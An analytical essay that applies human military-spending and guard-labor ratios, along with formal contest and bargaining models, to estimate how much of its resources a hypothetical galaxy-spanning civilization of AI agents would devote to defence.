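# Extrapolating human defence shares to spacefaring civilizations of AI agents

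## The ratios on Earth and the civilizations they are applied to

Human societies spend a few percent of what they produce on armed forces. Would a civilization of AI agents spread over many stars do the same, and how much would it lose if so? The agents are software systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. The civilization is hypothetical. It would consist of successors to today's systems, or to systems built elsewhere, that have settled a large part of a galaxy and live off its energy and matter. The answer matters to people who think about the very long run because the amounts are so large. A galaxy of 100 billion stars that spent 2.5 percent of its output on arms would give up the output of 2.5 billion stars for as long as the spending lasted, or of 25 billion stars if it spent 25 percent.

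Whether the loss is nearer 2.5 or 25 percent depends partly on what one counts. The defence share is the fraction of a society's resources that it spends on arms and armed forces against outsiders. It excludes guarding inside the society, which is part of what Bowles and Jayadev (2004), in *Guard Labor*, call guard labor, or work that protects claims and enforces rules instead of producing goods. Soldiers, police and private guards all do this work. Overhead is everything a society gives up for security. It includes the defence share, the guarding inside, and the output the society loses by arranging things to be safe, as when a company runs two small plants far apart because one big plant would make too good a target. A civilization with no army could therefore still have a large overhead.

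Overhead here means spending on arms and excludes the destruction caused by war. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries with competing claims to the same resource. Both arm first and then choose whether to fight or settle. War stops the trade between them and can destroy what they are fighting over, but it also locks in the winner's gains and ends the need to arm. A settlement avoids the destruction, but both sides may have to stay armed to maintain it, so a society can remain at peace and still pay for weapons forever. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) identifies this peacetime spending as the waste. A state that arms to deter its rival has less left to enjoy, which makes peace worth less to it and gives the rival more reason to arm.

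### Money spent on armed forces

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that world military spending in 2025 was $2,887 billion, or $352 per person. This was 2.5 percent of world output, up from 2.2 percent in 2016 and the highest share since 2009.

Few countries spend close to the average share of GDP on their militaries. Ukraine, fighting on its own soil, spent the equivalent of 40 percent of its GDP, followed by Algeria with 8.8 percent, Israel with 7.8 and Russia with an estimated 7.5. The United States, which accounts for a third of world military spending, spent 3.1 percent, and China an estimated 1.7. Among the forty biggest spenders, Switzerland and Mexico had the lowest shares, at 0.8 and 0.7 percent. Ireland spends 0.2 percent, the least in the European Union according to the Irish Examiner's *Ireland 'languishing' at bottom of EU defence spending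 table*, and some states have no military spending at all. Even without those states, the highest share is 200 times the lowest within one species and one year, mostly because countries face different threats. Applying "a few percent" to another kind of civilization therefore means applying an average of very different cases.

The figure also depends on what counts as military spending. SIPRI includes soldiers' pay and pensions, operations, equipment, military research, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped for military operations. It excludes policing, civil defence and veterans' benefits. Ukraine's 40 percent therefore covers troops, shells and drones, but not the cost of destroyed housing.

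Governments have reasons to shift the line between military and civilian spending. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to raise their spending target from 2 percent of GDP to 5 percent by 2035, according to SIPRI's *Military expenditure* (2026). At least 3.5 percent of GDP must go to the core military, and the rest can go to "defence- and security-related spending", which may include protecting infrastructure or preparing civilians for emergencies. SIPRI expects this to tempt governments to relabel civilian projects, and cites Italy's reported attempt to count the cost of a bridge to Sicily.

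### People who guard

In a 2014 newspaper article, Bowles and Jayadev counted 5.2 million guard workers in the United States in 2011. This is the best-known count of guard labor, and it came a decade after the paper that introduced the term. Carrigan quotes the article at length in *Digital Capitalism and Guard Labour*. Over a million of the workers were private security guards, about as many as the country had high school teachers. The rest were soldiers, the military's civilian staff, police, prison and court workers, and people who make weapons.

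The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 139.9 million employed civilians that year, so the 5.2 million amount to about 3.7 percent of civilian employment, or 3.4 percent of the civilian labour force, which also includes people looking for work. The 5.2 million include soldiers on active duty, while both denominators omit them, but adding a million or two soldiers to the denominators would barely change either percentage.

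Other definitions give very different numbers. A narrower one counts only "protective service workers". The economist Hart-Landsberg reproduces the list, which includes detectives, jailers, fish and game wardens, parking enforcement workers and airport screeners, but no soldiers or arms makers. Even the 5.2 million figure leaves out doormen at expensive apartment buildings and everyone who makes gates and locks.

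The broad definition, which Bowles and Jayadev started from in 2004, multiplies the figure by seven. It adds workplace supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed, which brings guard labor to 26.1 percent of the US labour force in 2002. Supervisors alone were 15.7 percent. The definition rests on a model of employment in which no contract can specify how hard a worker will try. The employer therefore pays somewhat more than the worker could get elsewhere, hires monitors, and dismisses people who slack. In this model, monitors enforce a claim on other people's effort and produce nothing themselves. The definition includes the unemployed because the prospect of joining them makes the threat of dismissal effective, and prisoners because the prospect of prison does the same for the enforcement of property.

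Real jobs do not fit this model neatly. Bowles and Jayadev acknowledge that a foreman both watches workers and solves their technical problems. Using official job descriptions, they estimated that supervisors made up 11.7 percent of the labour force in 1979. Survey data for 1980 gave 19.7 percent when counting people who directed the tasks of more than one subordinate, 15.4 percent when counting those who could reward or punish more than one, and 10.6 percent when counting only those who did both. Econlib (2007) objected to the whole category, noting that supervisors are the largest group in a measure its inventors had described as police, guards, soldiers "and others". According to Econlib, the economic historian Douglass North looked at much the same people, estimated that "transaction processing" made up half of US output, and thought they added value by making property rights work. If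 North is right, a good part of the 26.1 percent is coordination that any complex society would need, even one without theft or shirking.

Later work using the same broad approach has found an even larger share of guard labor. *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson, 2024) defines guard labor as occupations devoted to getting work out of other workers, and estimates that its share of the US labour force rose from 19.5 percent in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017.

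| Measure | What it counts | Year | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World military spending (SIPRI) | Money for forces, arms and military research | 2025 | 2.5% of output |
| US military spending (SIPRI) | The same | 2025 | 3.1% of output |
| US guard labor, 2014 count (quoted by Carrigan) | Soldiers, police, guards, prison and court staff, arms makers | 2011 | 5.2 million people, about 3.7% of civilian employment |
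| US guard labor, broad (Bowles and Jayadev) | The same groups plus supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed | 2002 | 26.1% of the labour force |
| US guard labor (Petach and Wilson) | Occupations devoted to getting work out of others | 2017 | 29.4% of the labour force |

All these headcounts leave out guarding that nobody does for a living. The share of the labour force in guard labor is less than half as large in Switzerland as in the United States, but Bowles and Jayadev warn against reading too much into that. Americans kept awake by a party may be more likely to call the police, while the Swiss may be more likely to call the neighbour. Settling the matter between neighbours also takes effort, which the statistics don't include.

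Overhead counts as a loss even if a society needs it, just as accountants subtract the wear on machines and buildings to calculate net income. Bowles and Jayadev propose subtracting the cost of upholding a society's institutions in the same way. For the United States that would be a big correction, since roughly one employee in five did guard labor by their broad measure (leaving out prisoners and the unemployed), while the wear on capital was about a tenth of GDP.

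### Why the two ratios do not add up

The 3.1 percent of US output that goes to the military and the 3.7 percent of US workers in guard labor cannot be added to give a total of 6.8 percent. The figures are from different years, the first is a share of money and the second a share of people, and they count some of the same activity. For example, in 2025 the United States allocated $13.9 billion to its Virginia-class submarines, and SIPRI's total includes all of that money, including what was spent on steel. The 2014 count of guard labor includes the welders who work on the hulls and the sailors who serve aboard, though their wages are already in the military budget. The overlap is only partial, because city police officers appear only in the guard labor count and the steel appears only in military spending.

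Calculating a proper total would mean removing soldiers, the military's civilian staff and arms makers from the guard count, then adding the cost of the remaining police, guards and court officers, including their equipment, to military spending. The total would certainly be above 3.1 percent and most likely below 6.8 percent.

The two kinds of ratio can also move in opposite directions. The military part of the Bowles and Jayadev measure fell from 5.4 percent of the labour force in 1966 to 1.5 percent in 2002, while the broad total kept rising because the numbers of supervisors, private guards and prisoners grew. A forecast that AI agents will need no armies would therefore be of little use in estimating their overhead.

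Where the workers are machines, the distinction between labor and equipment disappears. An agent that patrols a border costs only its hardware and power, whether one calls it a soldier or a weapon. A similar change happened on a small scale in American trucking in the 1980s, when companies fitted their trucks with trip recorders that logged speed and idle time. The recorders didn't help with coordination, since the company could read them only after the trip, but they did supervise the drivers, and drivers who had them drove slower. Bowles and Jayadev use the case to show the exercise of power at work. They admit that their count misses the people who built the recorders, so it leaves out guarding that had moved from a job to a device.

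For a civilization made up entirely of devices, the sensible unit is a share of energy, matter and computing. This avoids the double counting but not the problem of the Sicilian bridge, which is how to classify things with both civilian and military uses. In a talk on intergalactic war for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin says a civilization would use lasers to deflect incoming projectiles, but that any careful owner would install the same lasers anyway around a star whose light it harvests. It is unclear how much of such a laser belongs in the defence share.

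### What is different about the agents

The comparison with human societies rests on four assumed differences.

The agents can make credible commitments, which are promises that others can rely on because the agent making them cannot break them or will not want to. Human states sign treaties, but no court can force a great power to keep them.

One AI agent can read the program that another runs on and work out what that agent would do, whereas human governments have to infer intentions from speeches, spies' reports and troop movements.

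An agent can copy itself quickly, with its skills and goals intact, whereas a human soldier or supervisor takes about twenty years to raise and has interests of their own.

*Light delay* is the shortest possible time for a signal to travel between two places. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way from the Andromeda galaxy. Wiblin points out that an attacker in Andromeda would therefore be aiming a beam at where targets in the Milky Way had been some 5 million years before it arrived.

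Some of these assumptions are safer than others. Light delay is settled physics, and copying software is already routine. The assumptions about commitment and inspection are extrapolations. Today's large AI systems consist of billions of learned numbers that anyone with the file can copy but nobody can yet fully interpret, so having another agent's code is not enough to know what it will do.

Two further assumptions are that nothing travels faster than light, by wormhole or any other route, and that technology is mature, meaning that nothing of practical use remains to be invented. Wiblin adopts both for a war between civilizations that can use the energy and matter of a whole galaxy, which the literature often calls Kardashev type III, or K3. Human defence spending includes military research, which these civilizations would not need. The assumption of mature technology does not cover the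 centuries before maturity, when a rival might still invent something first.

Offence has the advantage when taking something requires fewer resources than holding it, and defence has it when the reverse is true. A state of technology in which holding requires far fewer resources is called defence dominance. Trager (2024) uses a formal model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* to argue that an offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under some conditions, contrary to the usual view that it makes the world more dangerous.

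People draw opposite conclusions from these premises. Some expect shrinking overhead, in which the share of resources devoted to security falls far below the human level, perhaps toward zero. Wiblin, who forecasts that little of the universe's resources will go to waste, is among them. Others expect growing overhead, in which agents of this kind devote a larger share to security than humans ever have in peacetime.

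## What sets the share spent on arms

Armed forces received 2.5 percent of world output in 2025, a share that reflects the borders, neighbours and weapons of that year. Agents spread over many stars would have none of these, so the average cannot be extrapolated to them, but a cause of military spending might be. Similarly, an estimate of an Antarctic research station's fuel use would rely on the relation between outdoor temperature and fuel use, which also holds in Europe, rather than on the average European heating bill. If countries arm more when an attack is more likely, and their reasons would apply to any society with something to lose, a forecaster can base an estimate on how likely attacks between stars would be.

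### Threat, wealth and inequality

Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, measured how much the risk of conflict adds to military budgets. Using data on 165 countries from 1950 to 2000, they first estimated each country's risk of entering a fatal military dispute, based on factors that international relations theorists consider important, such as democracy, trade and the balance of power. They then tested how well this predicted risk explained military spending. Comparing budgets directly with wars would have confused cause and effect, because a strong army may deter the attack it was built for. When the predicted risk was one percentage point higher, military spending was about 3 percent higher.

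That is 3 percent of the military budget, not 3 percent of GDP. A country that spends 2.5 percent of its GDP on arms would spend about 2.6 percent if its risk rose by one percentage point and about 3.4 percent if it rose by ten. Extrapolating the relation far beyond the data, from zero risk to certainty, would multiply spending by about 20, well short of the 200-fold spread between countries. Other things must matter too, such as whether a country is already fighting and how much it could lose. A country's military burden also tends to move with those of its neighbours, so part of the threat each country responds to is other countries' response to threats.

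As large European countries grew richer, the share of their population serving in armies rose for about nine hundred years, peaked in the early twentieth century, and has fallen since. Poor societies needed nearly everyone to farm. As farming became more productive, they could spare more people to fight. Later growth made soldiers expensive compared with equipment, so armies replaced people with machines. The figures before 1816 are rough estimates of wartime armies, so the long rise is less certain than the recent fall.

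The share of GDP spent on the military did not fall along with the share of the population serving in it, and has no clear long-run trend. It turns down at high incomes in data from war years alone, but not in data from all years. Between 1816 and 2007, each doubling of a country's income per head was associated with a rise of about 10 percent in the ratio of its military share of GDP to its military share of the population. In 1900, extrapolating the number of soldiers would have given a badly wrong forecast for the twentieth century.

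Among countries with the same income per head, those with larger economies relative to their opponents' spend a smaller share of GDP on the military. A country whose relative economic size is twice as large spends a share that is 7 to 9 percent lower, for example 2.3 percent of GDP instead of 2.5.

Guarding inside a society seems to depend more on inequality. Bowles and Jayadev estimated guard labor, broadly defined, in seventeen advanced economies. Its share of the labour force ranged from about a tenth to over a fifth and had a correlation of 0.91 with income inequality. Most of this came from supervisors, who made up 4.4 percent of the labour force in Sweden and about three times as much in the United States. In a separate survey, 39.2 percent of American craft workers had authority over other workers, compared with 9.7 percent of Swedish ones.

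The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the international data had no figures for police and private guards and counted supervisors using an occupational category that also contains legislators and senior officials. Bowles and Jayadev say that none of their associations establishes a cause. More recently, though, Petach and Wilson found a similar pattern across local labour markets in the United States, with more guard labor where household incomes were more unequal and less where more workers belonged to unions. National differences in laws and statistics cannot explain a pattern within one country, but other features of the more unequal places might.

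Differences in what countries produce do not fully explain how much guarding they do, either. Bowles and Jayadev compared manufacturing firms in five African countries and found that, after adjusting for the mix of industries, Zambia had two and a half times as many supervisors relative to the workforce as Ghana. They suggest that guarding takes a lot of resources wherever people disagree over things that contracts can't easily settle, such as a worker's effort. That explanation could apply to machines too, but it concerns guarding within a society. Explaining the defence share requires a model of rivals who have no authority above them.

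### A contest between equals

Economists usually model such rivalry as a contest in which each side gives up some production to improve its chance of taking or keeping what others want. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) surveys these models. The version below extends one of them from two rivals to any number and assumes that part of each rival's output is safe from the others. It illustrates how a few causes interact, and its numbers are not forecasts.

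Suppose there are N equal rivals, each with R units of resources. Each puts g units into arms and uses the remaining R − g to produce things it wants. Rivals cannot seize a fraction 1 − θ of this output, perhaps because it is too well hidden or would be worthless after a battle. The rest, θ, is the exposed fraction: the part of each party's output that a rival could seize by force. Everyone's exposed output goes into a common pool, and the rivals divide the pool according to how well armed they are. Rival i gets the share

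pᵢ = gᵢᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ + … + g_Nᵐ)

The exponent m is decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in arms turns into a larger share of what is contested. If one of two rivals has twice the arms of the other, it gets two-thirds when m is 1 and 59 percent when m is 0.5. When m is 0, arms make no difference and each rival gets half.

In one interpretation of m that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, each side's performance in battle is its quantity of arms multiplied by a random factor, and m is higher when that factor varies less. They also point out that pᵢ can be either a rival's chance of winning the whole pool in a war or its share of the pool in a settlement, and that the two are equivalent for rivals who care only about the average result. The model therefore also applies when rivals settle without fighting.

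Each rival ends up with its safe output plus its share of the pool:

(1 − θ)(R − gᵢ) + pᵢ × θ × (the combined output of all N rivals)

If nobody had arms, a rival could take the entire pool with a single gun, so universal disarmament is not stable without some further arrangement. To find the stable level of arms, we can start with everyone equally armed and compare what one party would gain from one more unit with what it would give up to get it.

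Suppose a rival spends one unit of its output on arms. Otherwise, it would have kept 1 − θ of that unit safely and put the remaining θ into the pool, getting back only θ/N. By spending the unit on arms, it therefore loses (1 − θ) + θ/N.

The benefit is a larger share of the pool. With everyone at g, one more unit of arms raises a rival's share by m(N − 1)/(N²g), and the pool contains Nθ(R − g). The rivals stop adding arms when the benefit equals the cost:

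[m(N − 1)/(N²g)] × Nθ(R − g) = (1 − θ) + θ/N

Multiplying both sides by Ng and solving for g gives the share of resources that each rival spends on arms:

g/R = mθ(N − 1) / [mθ(N − 1) + N(1 − θ) + θ]

This is the equilibrium share, meaning that no rival can do better by changing its own arms while the others keep theirs unchanged. The formula holds for m up to 1 but can fail at higher values, because when there are many rivals, one may do better to disarm and give up its exposed output. When m is 1, the formula simplifies to θ(N − 1)/N. When there are two rivals and all output is exposed, it becomes m/(m + 1), the result in Garfinkel and Skaperdas.

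For example, if two rivals have 100 units each, 5 percent of their output is exposed, and m is 1, the formula has each spend 2.5 units on arms and end up with 97.5. Either rival would be worse off if it alone changed its spending. If it raised its arms to 3.5 units, it would take 58 percent of the pool but produce less, and end up with 97.3. If it cut them to 1.5 units, it would produce more but get only 37.5 percent of the pool, and end up with 97.25. Yet both would have had 100 if neither had armed, because the pool is split evenly either way.

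### How large the share can get

The table applies the formula to a society with little to seize and to one where rivals could seize everything.

| Number of rivals | 5% exposed, m = 1 | 5% exposed, m = 0.5 | All exposed, m = 1 | All exposed, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 2.3% | 90% | 82% |
| Very many | 5% | 2.6% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Two rivals with everything exposed and m at 1 spend half of what they have. The human share of 2.5 percent fits an exposed fraction, θ, of 5 percent. This fraction can be small even though great powers could destroy each other's cities, because θ measures what an attacker could take and use. Destroying a factory makes the victim poorer without making the attacker richer, so missiles that threaten it raise θ very little. They also give the victim a reason to arm that the model leaves out.

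Adding rivals increases the share because each has less reason to enlarge the pool. With two rivals, a party gets back half of whatever it adds to the pool, but with a hundred it gets back only 1 percent, so building weapons becomes more attractive. When m is 1, the share can approach θ but never exceed it. A civilization with a million rivals could still spend little on arms if they had almost nothing that others could take.

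The same 2.5 percent could come from two rivals with 5 percent of their output exposed and m at 1, two rivals with nearly 10 percent exposed and m at 0.5, or a great many rivals with 2.5 percent exposed and m at 1. The main reason not to extrapolate the ratio by itself is that these situations would respond differently to the same change. If all the rivals merged into two blocs, for example, the military share would halve in the third case and stay the same in the first two.

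No one has measured θ or m for whole countries well enough to tell which situation applies. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions when they wrote their survey. Economists have since fitted such functions to battles of the seventeenth century and the Second World War, but a battle is a much narrower contest than the rivalry between two states, which takes place mostly in peacetime.

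The rivals on the right-hand side of the table might also spend too much to survive. Ten rivals with everything exposed and m at 1 would keep a tenth of their resources. If each needed a fifth to maintain itself, they could not all survive. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, reaches a similar conclusion about anarchy, which he defines as a system where participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Such a system is orderly, but it can last only if additional fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (m is low enough) and the participants' incomes stay above the minimum they need. Otherwise it collapses into formless disorder or gives way to something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

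So a share near 100 percent is unlikely to last long, even if the formula gives one. Some rivals would probably disappear or submit to others, which would lower N. The remaining rivals might then spend much less on arms.

### Growth and fixed costs

R does not appear in the formula for the share. If every rival becomes a thousand times richer, there is a thousand times as much to seize and each has a thousand times as much to spend on seizing it, so the two effects cancel. Growth alone would not reduce the share, and a galaxy would spend the same fraction as a planet if N, m and θ were the same. This agrees with modern history, in which growth reduced the number of soldiers but did not clearly reduce the share of money spent on armies.

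The result depends on the assumption, built into the formula for pᵢ, that only the ratio of arms matters, so 200 ships against 100 have the same prospects as 2 against 1. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares this with an alternative in which the difference matters, so 200 against 100 have the same prospects as 100 against none. Under the alternative, the share spent on arms depends on wealth. With two equal rivals and everything exposed, neither would arm at all until its wealth passed a fixed amount. Each would then spend everything above that amount on arms, so the share would approach 100% as they grew richer.

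For large forces, it seems better to assume that the ratio between the two sides matters rather than the difference. If only the difference mattered, 1,000,100 ships against 1,000,000 would be as one-sided as 100 against none, which is hard to believe. The difference may be more realistic for small forces, where a hundred extra ships can be the whole advantage. Human experience also supports the ratio somewhat, since the richest countries today do not spend most of their output on arms. But no one has seen rivals with anything like the resources of a galaxy, so it remains an assumption that the share spent on arms does not depend on wealth.

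Some security costs shrink relative to wealth because they do not depend on what rivals spend. If a network of sensors that watches a given region of space for incoming objects costs 1 percent of output when it is built, it will cost a thousandth of a percent after output has grown a thousandfold. Designing a secure operating system likewise costs the same whether one computer uses it or a trillion.

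Whether a cost is fixed depends on where the growth comes from. A civilization that grows by making better use of the same stars can keep its old sensors, while one that grows by settling new stars has more space to watch. An opponent can also make a fixed cost rise. If one side builds decoys to fool the sensors, the other needs better sensors, and each side's spending again depends on what the other can afford. Growth therefore helps most against threats that do not respond, such as asteroids and accidents, and least against rivals who grow just as fast.

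### Unequal rivals, repeated contests and fortifications

Real rivals are rarely equal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model two rivals that are equally productive, with everything exposed, but one is richer. If the gap is not too large, both buy the same quantity of arms. With m at 1 and resources of 120 and 80 units, each spends 50, which is 42 percent of the richer rival's resources and 63 percent of the poorer one's. Each then gets half of the combined output, so they end up equally well off. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side spends a larger share of its resources on arms because it has less to lose from neglecting production and more to gain from taking what the other produces.

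If one rival produces four times as much as the other from each unit of resources, and m is 1, the more productive rival buys half as many arms and gets only a third of the total, because it gives up more output for every weapon it builds. Some of this depends on the model's simple treatment of production, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the exact equality between richer and poorer rivals need not hold in a more general version. Still, the result suggests that shares in an unequal civilization could vary widely around the average, as they do on Earth, where countries that are poor relative to their opponents tend to spend a larger share.

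The formula also describes a contest that happens once. If the rivals meet repeatedly, they may stay disarmed because each knows that the others would arm in response if it did. Suppose m is 1, nobody has any arms, and all will arm permanently as soon as anyone does. The first to arm takes the whole pool once, and afterwards everyone spends the usual amount on arms. With two rivals, neither gains by arming first if each values the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one. With N rivals the threshold is N/(N + 1), so ten rivals would each have to value the next period at least 91 percent as much as the present one. A period is the time needed to notice that a rival has armed and respond, so slow communication lengthens it and makes disarmament harder to sustain.

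This calculation favours peace by assuming that the victims survive and can rearm. In Fearon's model, two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can limit their arms only as far as a "war constraint" allows, because below that level attacking becomes more attractive than continuing to cooperate. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that caring about the future can even cause wars. A victory may improve the winner's position for a very long time, while a settlement has to be renewed in every period, so a patient party may prefer to fight now. Patience alone is therefore not enough to predict a low share. It helps keep the share low if a cheat can gain only a little before the others react, but pushes it up if one quick victory could decide everything afterwards.

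A third simplification is that the formula treats a unit of arms as equally good for taking property and for holding it. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications, which can only protect. They show that an equilibrium can then exist in which nobody builds offensive weapons and every claim to property is completely secure. This peace may still use resources, because the fortifications have to be strong enough to make attack pointless.

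Garfinkel and Skaperdas present a simpler way to include defence, a function that gives one side an advantage when both have equal arms. If the defender wins 80 percent of the time against an equally armed attacker, the attacker needs four times the defender's arms for an even chance when m is 1, and sixteen times when m is 0.5.

A defensive advantage reduces spending on both sides. With a fixed prize of 100 units and m at 1, each side spends 25 units on arms if neither has an advantage. If the defender wins 80 percent of the time at equal strength, each spends 16, and at 99 percent each spends about 1. The attacker spends little because it has little chance of winning, and the defender then needs little to stay ahead. In this example, spending is highest when the sides are evenly matched, so it also falls when the attacker has the advantage, although the owner is then more likely to lose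 the prize. A strong defensive advantage is therefore among the best reasons to expect a low defence share, if it covers most of what a civilization owns.

### Where the four differences enter

In the model, whether AI agents would spend a smaller share on arms than human states depends on whether there would be fewer independent rivals, whether less of what they own would be exposed, and whether a lead in arms would matter less. If only one agent remained, the formula would give a share of zero, although that agent might still have to guard against faults and disloyalty inside itself. Each of the four features that distinguish the agents from human states could lower or raise the share, depending on how it works in practice.

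| Feature of the agents | How it could lower the share | How it could raise the share |
|---|---|---|
| Credible commitment | Lower N, if rivals merge into one agent; lower θ, if they bind themselves not to seize things | Higher θ, if agents can bind themselves to carry out threats and so extort what they could not profitably take |
| Inspection of code | Lower θ, if agents can check that a promise not to attack is real | Higher m, if knowing an opponent's plans takes the luck out of fighting |
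| Copying | Lower θ, if backups elsewhere make an agent hard to destroy or coerce | Higher N, if copies come to want different things |
| Distance | Lower θ, if most property costs more to reach than it is worth | Higher N, if remote parts of a civilization become independent |

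## Binding agreements not to fight and not to arm

A binding agreement between two agents never to attack each other lowers the defence share much less than a binding agreement not to arm. Both agents still have a reason to arm if they have only agreed not to fight, because the better-armed side can usually insist on a better deal even when nobody fires a weapon.

### Why rational parties fight

War is destructive, so two sides that can foresee how a war would end should be able to agree on that result without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

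The same holds when one side is stronger. Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A a fraction a of what is at stake and B a fraction b. Both sides prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − a and p + b. If A has a 90 percent chance of winning the $100, it will insist on at least $70, but B would rather concede that than fight.

The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the stakes are divisible. Fearon thinks states can usually get around indivisible stakes with side payments or lotteries, as Mafia families apparently did to divide up construction contracts. A lottery only helps if the loser accepts the result, which is why Powell (2006) regards indivisible stakes as a commitment problem and not a separate cause of war.

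In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies the puzzle to artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. Leaving aside agents that prefer conflict, Clifton gives three main reasons why rational agents might fail to reach a deal they all want.

One obstacle to a deal is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate both. If both states in Fearon's example were certain of victory, each would demand at least $80. No deal is possible once each puts its own chance of winning above 70 percent.

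The two sides may also be unable to commit to a settlement. Both may like it but know that one of them will have a reason to break it later.

The last is miscoordination. Many settlements may be better than war for everyone, and each side may hold out for a different one.

Binding commitment removes the inability to commit by definition. It also helps with private information if agents can prove what they reveal, because an agent can then disclose a secret on condition that the other binds itself not to exploit it. But agents can still miscoordinate. Clifton cites a theorem about agents that have no secrets, can make their commitments conditional on each other's, and can toss a coin together. For such agents, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be stable. The theorem covers a great many outcomes and doesn't help the agents choose among them.

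### Peace with weapons

Suppose two agents have 100 units of resources each, all of them exposed, and decisiveness (m in the contest formula) is 1. They bind themselves never to fight and agree to divide their combined output in proportion to their arms, since that is what each could expect from a war. Each still spends 50 units, half its resources, on arms, just as it would have without the agreement. With the rest they produce 100 units between them and take 50 each.

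Now suppose that before either agent has any weapons, both bind themselves to an even split, regardless of what weapons either acquires later. Weapons can then no longer increase an agent's share, so neither agent builds any, and each ends up with 100 units.

An agreement can also fall between the two. If a fraction w of the split depends on arms and the rest is divided evenly, the effect is the same as multiplying m by w, and each agent spends w/(1 + w) of its resources on arms.

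| How the agents divide their output | Each spends on arms | Each ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by arms | 50 | 50 |
| Half by arms, half evenly | 33 | 67 |
| One-tenth by arms, the rest evenly | 9 | 91 |
| Evenly, whatever arms they have | 0 | 100 |

If arms decided only about a fortieth of how resources were split, the agents would spend 2.5 percent on arms, the same share as humans, even if everything they owned could be taken. A low share may mean that rivals have little to take from each other, or that they mostly settle disputes by means other than strength.

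*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares division rules that bargaining theorists had proposed for other reasons. In its model, two parties each own some land securely and both claim a further piece. Each party first divides its labour between making guns and working the land, and then the two share the disputed piece by a rule that both expect.

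Under the "split-the-surplus" rule, each party gets what it could expect from a fight plus half of what peace saves. A gun raises its owner's share by improving the owner's prospects in a fight, and the other party bears part of the cost because less is left to divide. Under the "equal sacrifice" rule, each party gives up the same amount relative to the best deal it could hope for. A gun then helps its owner only indirectly, by making the other party's best deal worse, and it directly reduces the owner's own best deal. Two equal parties therefore buy fewer guns under equal sacrifice and end up better off. When the parties are very different or the disputed land is unimportant, no rule is clearly best.

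Anbarci and colleagues think this gives public disapproval of threats a practical purpose, even though the people who express it are usually armed themselves. If disapproval makes settlements depend less on force, arms are less worth having.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the comparison to parties that also trade with each other. At least one of these two rules can support peace with no arms when the gains from trade are large, but every rule compared leaves some arming when the gains are small. In *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012) add formal institutions to such norms and show that societies with a potential for conflict can spend a lot or a little on arms, depending on their norms and institutions.

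In Fearon's 2018 model, too, arms influence how states settle other disputes, as well as deterring attacks and taking territory. Agents that understood each other perfectly could still incur the waste in that model, because it does not come from states misjudging each other's intentions.

States could in principle negotiate over arms as they do over war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider arming the greater puzzle, since wars are rare and arming is nearly universal. They argue that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also show an enemy where to strike. They find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

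An armed peace can cost more than a war. Coe (2012) calls this "costly peace" in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* and uses the cost of arming to explain the Iraq War. Suppose an armed peace costs two rivals a total of 5 units a year, while a war would destroy 60 units once and leave a single winner with no need for arms. After twelve years, the war would have been cheaper. Fearon assumes that a settlement costs nothing to maintain when he argues that some settlement always beats war. Patient agents may therefore find it hard to agree not to fight unless they can also agree not to arm.

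### Merging instead of arming

Unlike states, agents that can design their own successors can agree to a merger, also called a value handshake. They build a joint successor, hand over all their resources to it, and cease to exist as separate agents. The successor pursues a weighted mix of their goals. If one agent wanted telescopes and the other wanted gardens, the successor builds both, in proportions that depend on the weights. Because the original agents no longer exist, no trust between them is needed after the merger, and the defence share falls to zero.

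Strength still affects the weights. An agent that would do well in an arms race has no reason to accept a low weight just because the race has not happened. Without running the race, the agents can work out how it would end and build the result into the successor. If each has 100 units and would end the race with 50, they merge on equal terms and each gets the equivalent of 100.

If they have 120 and 80 units, the race would still leave each with 50, so they again merge on equal terms. The richer agent gets 100 units, which is 20 fewer than if nobody could arm but twice what the race would have left it. An agent that already has a weapon capable of destroying half of what its rival values could trade the weapon for a higher weight without using it. Power would still decide who gets what, but nobody would have to waste resources on using or displaying it, which is the best argument for expecting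 overhead near zero.

The argument works only if the weights reflect the arms that each agent could have built, not the arms it has. Otherwise both would arm before merging. Even then, if an agent's weight depends on how fast it could have armed, it has a reason to build shipyards and weapons laboratories that it would not otherwise want. The agents could avoid this by basing the weights on what each had at some date before either expected a merger. But they would have to agree on the date, and an agent that has grown stronger since then would want a later one.

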